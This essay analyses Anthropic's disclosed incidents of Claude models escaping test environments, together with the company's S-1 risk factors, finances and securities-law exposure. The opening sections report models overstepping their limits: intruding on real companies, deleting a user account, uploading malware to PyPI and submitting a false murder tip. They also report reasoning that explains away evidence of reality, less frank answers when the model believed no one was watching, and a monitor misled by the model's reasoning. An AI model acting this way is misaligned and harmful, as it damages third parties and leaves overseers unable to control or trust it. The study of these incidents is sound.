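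Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional company in its exercise. This probably happened in April, the date Anthropic gives for the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July. In four separate runs, the model failed to find the flag on its assigned target, searched more widely and came across the real company's website. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it also downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

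An internal research model, which Anthropic has not named, lost its target when the test environment shut down the target machine after 24 hours. A date in the model's reasoning suggests this happened in June. The model reached the internet while looking for the machine. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

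The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The company has not published the date. The model uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, so that the fictional company in its exercise would install it. PyPI removed the program within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security firms that install new software to check it for threats. One firm's scanner leaked login details to the model, which used them to get into the firm's live database.

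To upload the program, Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for money to pay for a number and, when that failed, found an email provider that didn't require one. Early on, it had written that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. One of its reasons was that the systems gave the year as 2026.

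### What Anthropic did

Anthropic found the Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and research model cases on July 24, a day after it began searching 141,006 test runs. It contacted Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27. When it published its account on July 30, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found the Opus 4.6 case and told the affected party.

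Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to adopt new rules, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Under these rules, testers should check before each test that the environment is sealed and confirm that the task is possible. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a model that is only told it has no access has no rule to follow if that turns out to be wrong.

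The faulty connection does not explain every case. On August 4, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during cybersecurity testing in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The false tip and other smaller cases

On October 9, Anthropic published a report on less serious behaviour in its tests and internal use. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. It had also submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

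One of the forms was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. On July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. The model landed on a page about one of these murders and submitted a tip through the police form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe the killer.

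The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". They found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. The model therefore broke no explicit rule by submitting one, and it did not gain unauthorised access because anyone could use the form. But it made up evidence about a murder, which was wrong even without a rule against it. Haiku 4.5 was also the first model to stop using blackmail in Anthropic's staged tests, so good behaviour in those tests did not ensure good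 behaviour elsewhere.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the false tip less well than the cases in which Claude got around a limit or a fee, because Claude does not seem to have faced a restriction when it sent the tip. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

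### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged its cybersecurity incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model in a test. On this view, the models attacked real systems mainly because Anthropic had told them that everything they could reach was simulated.

Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to carry on even when this could cause harm.

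The experiments on Mythos 5 support this conclusion. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. It could therefore read the evidence correctly but rarely did so while pursuing the flag.

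The researchers also reran the model from the point just before it committed to the malicious upload. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it acted outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without these signs. A plain statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to upload the program.

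Reminders worked only briefly. When researchers told Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems in its task, it stopped immediately in 90% of reruns. If it took three more steps after the reminder, the figure fell to 40%. An instruction at the start of a 20-hour job may therefore give little protection by the end.

Opus 4.7 responded much better to being told that it lacked permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered reruns, compared with about 23% when a notice on the company's system said access was not permitted and none when the person running the test said so. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented this intrusion, which supports part of Anthropic's original explanation.

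In July, Anthropic had cited the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but when researchers reran the model from the same point, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. When they gave it a clear way to abandon the task without penalty, it always did so soon after losing its target. Much of the danger seems to come from giving a model an impossible task and no way to quit.

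Anthropic told investors it had found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also found no coordination between agents, and it considers the misalignment a more serious form of behaviour that it had seen before. But its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, because it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality and simulation and could not be solved within its limits.

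The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* is less reassuring. It accepts that staying on task is a meaningful distinction, but calls it "the whole worry in miniature" because a model that will cross a real boundary to finish its work has already failed at safety, whether or not it has any other goal. A security consultant who broke into the wrong company and deleted a customer's account could not excuse it by saying it was part of the job.

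The disagreement is mostly about which fact matters more. Anthropic's distinction helps predict what a model will do next, since a model with hidden goals would probably be harder to correct and more likely to hide what it did. The distinction makes no difference to the organisations whose systems the models entered. The opposing reading is also more relevant to Anthropic's safety research, because a model that explains away inconvenient evidence to finish a hacking exercise might do the same to finish a study.

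Anthropic's training decisions probably contributed. It made two versions of Mythos 5, and only one was trained with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. The company suspected these exercises made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake based on imperfect information. People made this decision, but it shows how weak evidence about safety training can affect a model that customers use.

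### Whether newer models behave better

In September, Anthropic published results from simulations based partly on the incidents. In one, the only way to complete a hacking exercise was to go outside its limits, and researchers counted how often the model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. In another, a model could finish a coding task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

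| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newer models were much less likely to try to leave the sandbox. In the hacking exercise, however, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and, by a smaller margin, Opus 4.8, but no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which had both been involved in real intrusions. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

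Help Net Security reported that in the November tests of a deliberately weakened sandbox, Opus 5.5 reached outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 39% for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement had therefore come by September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Mythos 5 was also an unusually bad baseline.

Mythos 5.2 may have scored low partly because it suspected it was being tested, and a low score does not rule out the behaviour. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the September simulation, but Anthropic disclosed that an external partner had seen the same model exploit a weakness in a sandbox to read files outside it. The company rated that incident low in severity.

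### Access, sabotage and concealment

By the time Anthropic warned that its models could gain unauthorised access to outside systems, they had already done so. The incidents also support the company's doubts about how well it can measure alignment.

These incidents are not evidence of sabotaged safety research, because the models were the subjects of the tests and had no part in judging the results. They were trying too hard to succeed, and none of them tried to spoil a test or lower its own score.

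Anthropic also found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, but that finding covers only its own four incidents. A simulation that Anthropic built from those incidents and AISI's also tested whether models would try to deceive code reviewers. Anthropic's account of its four incidents includes no such attempt, so this part of the test may have come from the AISI case.

Weaker evidence suggests that Mythos 5 was not entirely frank. When researchers asked whether its actions could cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers. This rose to 27% when they told it that the people running the test would not read the reply. Anthropic does not consider this a large effect, and it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

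A model can unintentionally mislead its overseers. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the records of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

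## How a safety failure would become a financial loss

Anthropic disclosed three of its four intrusions on July 30, a month into its third quarter. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that revenue for that quarter still rose 47%, to $17 billion. Growth had been 144% the quarter before, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to other causes, including Claude models that users disliked and a strong new model from OpenAI. If the disclosures drove customers away, the effect was too small to see in these figures.

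But the intrusions did limited harm, so they are a poor guide to what a serious failure would cost. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists several ways such a failure could lead to losses for investors: legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

### Customers who can leave

In its S-1, Anthropic told investors that businesses expect safety from it, so an incident could do "disproportionate" harm to its brand and revenue. After an incident, a bank that chose Claude because its compliance department trusted Anthropic would have more reason to leave than a bank that was looking for the lowest price.

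Many customers could leave quickly. Businesses that pay by usage provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, or $13.1 billion, in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Many contracts let customers cut their use or cancel with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it earned in the second quarter. It has been offering lower prices to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years.

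Existing customers have also sharply increased their spending. Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much by September. Without long contracts, that spending can also fall quickly, although a firm that has built Claude into its daily work would need time to switch.

The loss would depend largely on what customers thought of the alternatives. If they blamed Anthropic's carelessness, they could switch to a competitor. If the incident exposed a weakness in how every developer tests its models, they might have no safer alternative, and some would use less AI.

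### The newest models

Anthropic also told investors that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. Revenue that quarter was $16.956 billion, so these models brought in more than $13.5 billion, or over $147 million a day.

Delaying a release would put only part of that at risk, because most customers would keep using the previous model. If Anthropic released a model six weeks late, and a tenth of the spending that would have gone to it went to a competitor instead, Anthropic would lose about $620 million in sales, based on the third quarter's rate of $6.2 billion every six weeks. Its operating loss for that whole quarter was $567 million.

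The 80% figure probably overstates how much customers need the latest model. Anthropic replaces its models often, and if customers switch to each new version when it comes out, recent models will account for most sales even if many customers would have been content with the old ones.

Damaged safety research could cost Anthropic much more if it discovered the damage after releasing a model. If Anthropic had used a faulty test to approve only one model, it could withdraw that model and offer its predecessor. But if Claude had put the fault into a tool that Anthropic used to test all its recent models, the company would have reason to doubt most of its products at once. It could keep selling them while it repeated the tests, but without the evidence it had relied on to release them.

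### Bills that continue when sales fall

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later, these costs came to 55% of revenue. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that revenue had grown faster than the cost of capacity the company had ordered in advance. If revenue instead fell by a fifth while computing costs stayed the same, those costs would rise from 55% of revenue to 69%.

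Published totals for Anthropic's future commitments range from $276.2 billion, in Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, to $900.9 billion, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a figure in between. They differ mainly because they count different things:

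| Total | What it counts | Given by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $276.2 billion | Minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing from all the main suppliers, including up to $120.5 billion from SpaceX | Kahn |
| $542–567 billion | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, plus $125–150 billion of capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
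| Up to $750 billion | Cloud computing plus deals to lease chips | Kahn |
| About $800 billion | A rough total from shortly before Anthropic published its own | Mowshowitz |
| $895.4 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November 2 amendment | Rijo |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase commitments and leases in the November 10 amendment | EconoTimes |

The $750 billion appears to be the sum of the $475 billion, the upper estimate of $150 billion for later capacity, and $125.2 billion in rent for data centres dedicated to Anthropic.

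None of these totals is the amount Anthropic would owe if its sales collapsed. It must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums however little capacity it uses, and it can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them. But the payments fall due only as the suppliers deliver the capacity. The SpaceX agreements are easier to leave because, from early 2027, either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic expects them to cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, so cancelling would cut its costs by about $37 billion a year.

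According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has $70.7 billion in commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would come to slightly less, $67.8 billion. Commitments due by the end of 2030 total $451.6 billion, an average of about $106 billion a year. A safety failure could therefore cause serious trouble just by stopping Anthropic's revenue from growing, even if no customers left.

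Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it raised any money from the public. That is enough to cover the first year's commitments twice. At a conference in December 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic plans its computing around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten. This is prudent, but a forecast based on ordinary demand may not account for a kind of failure the company has never had.

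Anthropic could also lose some of its other financial protection when it most needed it. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion in further financing, but it can defer part of that money if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Mills adds that failing to meet some obligations could put Anthropic in default on others, which would force it to repay debts early and might cost it access to computing. Losing that access would leave it with less computing power to repeat its safety tests.

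### Insurance

Insurance normally replaces a rare, large loss with a regular, affordable premium. This works for house fires because few houses burn on the same day. But copies of one AI model could make the same mistake for thousands of customers at once, and insurers would receive those customers' claims together.

Anthropic warned that losses from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover, Nolan reported. The company would have to pay the uncovered losses itself, as far as it could.

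Shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of harm, at least $4 trillion would fall on victims, insurers or governments. The financial risk to investors therefore understates the harm from the worst outcomes and gives investors too little reason to pay for preventing them.

Amodei argues that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety, because the incentives are misaligned.

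### Regulators and courts

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was already investigating Anthropic when the company filed its S-1. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the agency had demanded documents from both companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

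The FTC is using its power over unfair or deceptive practices, so the accuracy of Anthropic's safety claims could matter. If a model had undermined the research behind one of those claims, the company might have unknowingly misled its customers.

Governments can also act before experts agree that a danger is real. In June 2026, the US government flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous over a flaw the company called minor. Fortune (2026) reported that dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed ability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code.

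The Pentagon dispute shows how long the uncertainty can last. In February, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, and could lead customers to delay or abandon purchases. The dispute began because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, so the company can also lose customers by being cautious.

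EconoTimes reports that in another lawsuit, nonprofits in California have asked a court to stop several AI developers from building or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own. If a court imposed these limits on Anthropic, the company would lose a central part of its business plan.

### Why Anthropic automates research anyway

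Anthropic could reduce many of these risks by using its models less in research, but it considers automated research necessary to compete.

The revenue figures help explain why. Anthropic earns most of its money from recent models, and its customers can leave if a competitor's are better. Nolan reports that price cuts with new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. The company must keep growing to meet its computing commitments. If models can help find improvements faster, Anthropic can release better products sooner and get more from computing power it has to pay for anyway.

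Anthropic acknowledged to investors that precautions "could slow our capability gains". The delay a precaution causes is easier to see than its benefit. If researchers spend three extra weeks checking work that Claude did and find nothing, the model is visibly three weeks late, but nobody can tell whether the checks were unnecessary or missed a problem. Managers who judged precautions only by visible results would tend to do too little checking.

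### The November delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. It lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

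*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed laws to slow AI development. One would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time each measure would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates:

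| Measure | Estimated postponement |
| --- | --- |
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities: 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI development accelerates | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: about 3.5–5 months |

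The six-week delay gains only 5–7% of its length. Other research and development continues in the meantime, so researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this gain. The estimate for the longest wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these numbers depend on an uncertain forecast of how AI will develop, but the difference between the first measure and the others is large enough to be informative. Unlike a single delay, repeated waits keep each new model from speeding up work on the next.

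Even so, the delay might achieve more than the 2–3 days suggests, because six weeks of alignment work could make the next model safer even if dangerous capabilities arrived at almost the same time. Amodei considers the delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could therefore be expensive for Anthropic while doing little to slow the field.

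Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay cost Anthropic. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be a real cost. Records of how Anthropic used its computing power before and during the delay could help settle this.

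The 14-day wait is more relevant to the warning in the S-1 because it limits how soon a new model can help build its successor. But as described, it applies to capabilities research and would not stop Anthropic from using a new model for safety research on the first day, even though a misaligned model could do a lot of damage there. Extending the wait to important safety studies would fix this, but the most capable model could not help with those studies for two weeks.

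Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down much unless its competitors did too. The November measures fit that reading fairly well. The company accepted a limited delay and a short wait on its own, and asked for laws that would impose the longer wait on everyone. A rule that applied to every company would cost Anthropic less than one it adopted alone, because customers could not move to a competitor that had ignored it.

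### Whether safety sells

Amodei believes competition can make companies safer. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company adopts a responsible practice and attracts good staff because of it, which pushes its competitors to copy the practice. Amodei says this has happened repeatedly in recruitment and sometimes happens with customers. If it happens often enough, Anthropic's spending on safety is partly an investment in its business.

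SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, written when the company first submitted its draft S-1, says that if investors pay a premium for Anthropic's shares, that would suggest safety adds value. But it adds that if OpenAI releases a stronger model first, analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe, and its executives will have to defend the delay to angry investors.

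The successful share sale does not settle the matter, because Anthropic's revenue growth was reason enough to buy the shares. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

The voting structure protects executives who want to be cautious, because angry investors could not outvote the founders. But those investors could sell their shares. If that lowered the share price, Anthropic would find it more expensive to raise money for its computing commitments, and its staff's shares would be worth less.

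Customers are probably most willing to pay for safety they can see. A business will notice if Claude deletes its files or leaks its data, and may pay more for a model that doesn't. But it can't see whether Claude did careless work on a safety study inside Anthropic, so it has little reason to reward the company for checking that work thoroughly. Outside evaluators could make the quality of this research more visible and help customers compare it across AI companies.

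Commercial pressure also existed before the share sale. When Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over the one with more safety training, it was still a private company and did not yet need revenue from its models to cover $900 billion of commitments.

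## What a warning in a securities filing is worth

Although Anthropic has a reason to reassure customers about safety, securities law gives it a reason to sound worried. If a company warns investors about a danger before they buy, the warning helps it in court should the danger come true, whereas a company that left the danger out may have to compensate them. Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have wanted the warning about safety research in the S-1 even if they thought the danger was remote.

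### What the law requires

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure rules, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a speculative or risky investment. A factor is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must explain how each factor affects the company or its shares. It doesn't have to estimate how likely each risk is, which is one reason Anthropic gave no probabilities.

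The SEC has tried to keep risk factor sections short. It discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company, and since 2020 it has required a summary of at most two pages when the section runs past 15 pages. Anthropic's section ran to about 90 pages.

Companies write at such length largely because of Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets investors sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, and most don't have to prove that they read the document. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company can't.

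Under Section 11, someone who paid $80 for a share in an offering and sold it for $50 could claim up to $30, less any part of the fall the company could show had another cause. Nobody can recover more than the offer price, so Anthropic could in theory owe up to about $81.3 billion, the amount it raised.

Forecasts usually have more protection. Since 1995, companies already on the stock market have been largely safe from private lawsuits over forecasts that they label as forecasts and accompany with meaningful warnings, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from this protection. Anthropic could therefore more easily defend a forecast about its models made in a quarterly report next year than one made in its S-1. Judges have developed a similar defence that can cover initial offerings, but it depends on warnings that address the particular forecast, which gives lawyers a reason to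 write specific warnings.

Much of what Anthropic says about alignment is opinion. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about Section 11, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached that opinion. If a company wrote that it believed its safety tests were sound, without mentioning that the model being tested had graded most of them, investors might have a case even if the belief was sincere.

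A company therefore risks little by writing that something could happen, though it risks a great deal by stating a false fact. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that a danger is serious. If companies would warn of it 95% of the time when it is serious and 80% of the time when it is remote, a warning should raise their estimate only to about 12%.

Now suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that a company's models have broken into someone else's systems, and the company tells them they have. If a company would say this 80% of the time when it was true and 1% of the time when it was false, investors should raise their estimate to about 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show why Anthropic's statements of fact deserve much more weight than its statements about what could happen.

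### When "could" is misleading

A seller who tells a buyer that the basement could flood, but not that it flooded last month, misleads the buyer without saying anything false. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has applied this reasoning to risk factors in two important cases.

In 2018, Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed users' private data on its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors described privacy failures as something that could happen. In 2021, a court ruled that such warnings can mislead investors if they don't reveal that a risk has already come true. Alphabet later settled the case for $350 million.

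Facebook warned that improper access to its users' data could harm its business, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit allowed investors to sue over that warning too, even though the harm to its business was not yet apparent when Facebook wrote it. Facebook argued that readers understand risk factors to be about the future. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the question, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling stands.

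In both cases, the court decided only that the investors could go ahead with their claims. The investors also sued under a different law, which requires proof of intent or recklessness. But whether the wording misleads is much the same question under Section 11.

Anthropic's warning mostly passes this test. Mills reports that the company disclosed its models' intrusions as fact and described one in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. Anthropic also wrote that people or models "have been" able to get around its safeguards, and that this might happen again. The two rulings encourage this kind of wording.

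Anthropic's wording is more doubtful where it says that misaligned behaviour in internal use "could" result in models operating outside its intended controls. A critic could say that this had already happened, because seventeen days before the filing Anthropic had reported that Claude had worked around restrictions during tests and internal use. Anthropic could reply that it had published those cases, that they did little harm, and that it disclosed worse ones in the same filing. This seems a good answer, since nobody who read about the intrusions would conclude that Claude always stays within its limits.

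Anthropic reported no sabotage of its safety research, and the rulings also make that more informative. If it knew of a serious case, warning only that models "could undermine that work" would repeat the mistake investors accused Alphabet and Facebook of making. Investors can reasonably infer that Anthropic knew of no such case, though not that none had occurred.

The phrase most vulnerable to the test is "may imminently meet", which Anthropic used about its threshold for dramatically faster progress. If its own estimates showed that it had already crossed the threshold when the registration statement took effect, it would have presented a fact as a possibility. Anthropic added the phrase in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), four days after METR's staff finished their work at the company. Rijo explains that a first amendment usually answers the SEC's comments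 or updates the accounts, and that this one updated the accounts. Anthropic could have done that without mentioning the threshold, so it probably thought that leaving the threshold out had become a legal risk.

### Candour and understatement

Mills, who considers the filing unusually candid, writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go "to such existential extremes" in its risk factors. A chart with Mills's article puts their length at 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta. But Quantinuum's total shows that a company can have long risk factors without making a technology that might threaten humanity. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies public offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common.

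Anthropic's disclosures could hurt the company, which is better evidence of candour. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that regulators have used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny and could treat it more strictly than "less transparent competitors". Anthropic also warned that opponents might use its public statements about AI risks against it in court.

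The State of AI, an online publication, argues that the S-1 should count for more than Anthropic's earlier warnings. Talking about existential risk had done the company little harm and had helped set it apart from competitors, but Anthropic is legally liable for its statements in a prospectus. This is a good reason to believe the filing's statement that four models entered outside systems. It is a much weaker reason to believe the warnings about what "could" happen, because companies mostly face liability for warning too little.

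Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic warned too little. In his view, the company wants credit for an important mission but also wants to "sound as much as possible like a normal company", so it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The passage Lansing quotes supports this. Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and by others, so investors learn that some people are worried but not whether the company agrees with them.

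In the same sentence, Anthropic says the danger depends on whether developers use "appropriate safeguards". A reader could easily conclude that such safeguards exist and that Anthropic knows how to use them. Elsewhere in the risk factors, Anthropic concedes that its safeguards are incomplete and that it may become less able to measure how aligned its models are. An investor has to read both passages to see how serious the problem could be.

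The flat wording has an innocent explanation. Anthropic can easily prove that people have raised concerns, while stating its own view on human extinction would invite argument about how it had reached that view. Nolan also points out that Anthropic has long been vocal about the risks, so it was not hiding them. But the wording is still an understatement, because someone who knew only the prospectus would not learn from "concerns have been raised" how high the chief executive has put the probability that AI destroys humanity.

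Anthropic says plainly that its models do safety research and have become better at concealment, but it describes the consequences mildly, mainly as a problem for its products and business.

### Losses to investors and to everyone else

A risk factor is supposed to describe risks to the business. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) traces the prospectus back to the railway manias, when investors needed to know what could go wrong for them. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that AI needs a second document about what could go wrong for everyone else.

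In its risk factors, Anthropic presents harms to the public as possible costs to the company. Chakravorti compares these risk factors with a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam, that records who was harmed by each one. The register includes a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. Anthropic's prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and doesn't mention the loss of skills.

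Both omissions matter for safety research. If researchers get used to accepting Claude's results, they may become worse at noticing when it is wrong, and Anthropic would be relying on them more just as they became less able to help. Chakravorti's proposed "Public Risk Statement" would require a company to name the people who review the AI's work and show that they have enough time, information and power to reject it. Anthropic could disclose this about its own safety researchers without revealing how it trains its models.

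Blaming Anthropic for this gap is a little unfair, since Item 105 covers risks to an investment. But as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti says its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results. The periodic report would be a more natural place than an S-1 to explain what a failure of safety research would mean for people who own no shares.

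### A warning without a promise

Anthropic can be liable under Section 11 for misleading investors about what its models do, but not for letting the models do it. The company can warn investors that misaligned models might undermine its safety research, then give those models more of the research, and still meet its obligation to investors as long as the disclosure remains accurate and complete.

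Anthropic's reference to its Responsible Scaling Policy does little to change this. Crossing the threshold triggers extra safety requirements, but Anthropic writes the policy. The August Risk Report lists an "updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the recent changes. Investors should know that the company can move the threshold, though doing so may be sensible as it learns more.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed and which took effect in 2026, comes closer to binding the company. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter. Lansing considers SB 53 far weaker than SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Anthropic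 opposed and the governor vetoed.

### Warnings as marketing

A warning can also be an advertisement, because investors may conclude that a product is very valuable if the company says it might transform or endanger the world. Barnes (2026), in *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, describes an ordinary S-1 as part box-checking and part sales pitch. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presented the share offering itself as a step towards reducing AI's risks. Lansing adds that stressing the dangers publicly makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

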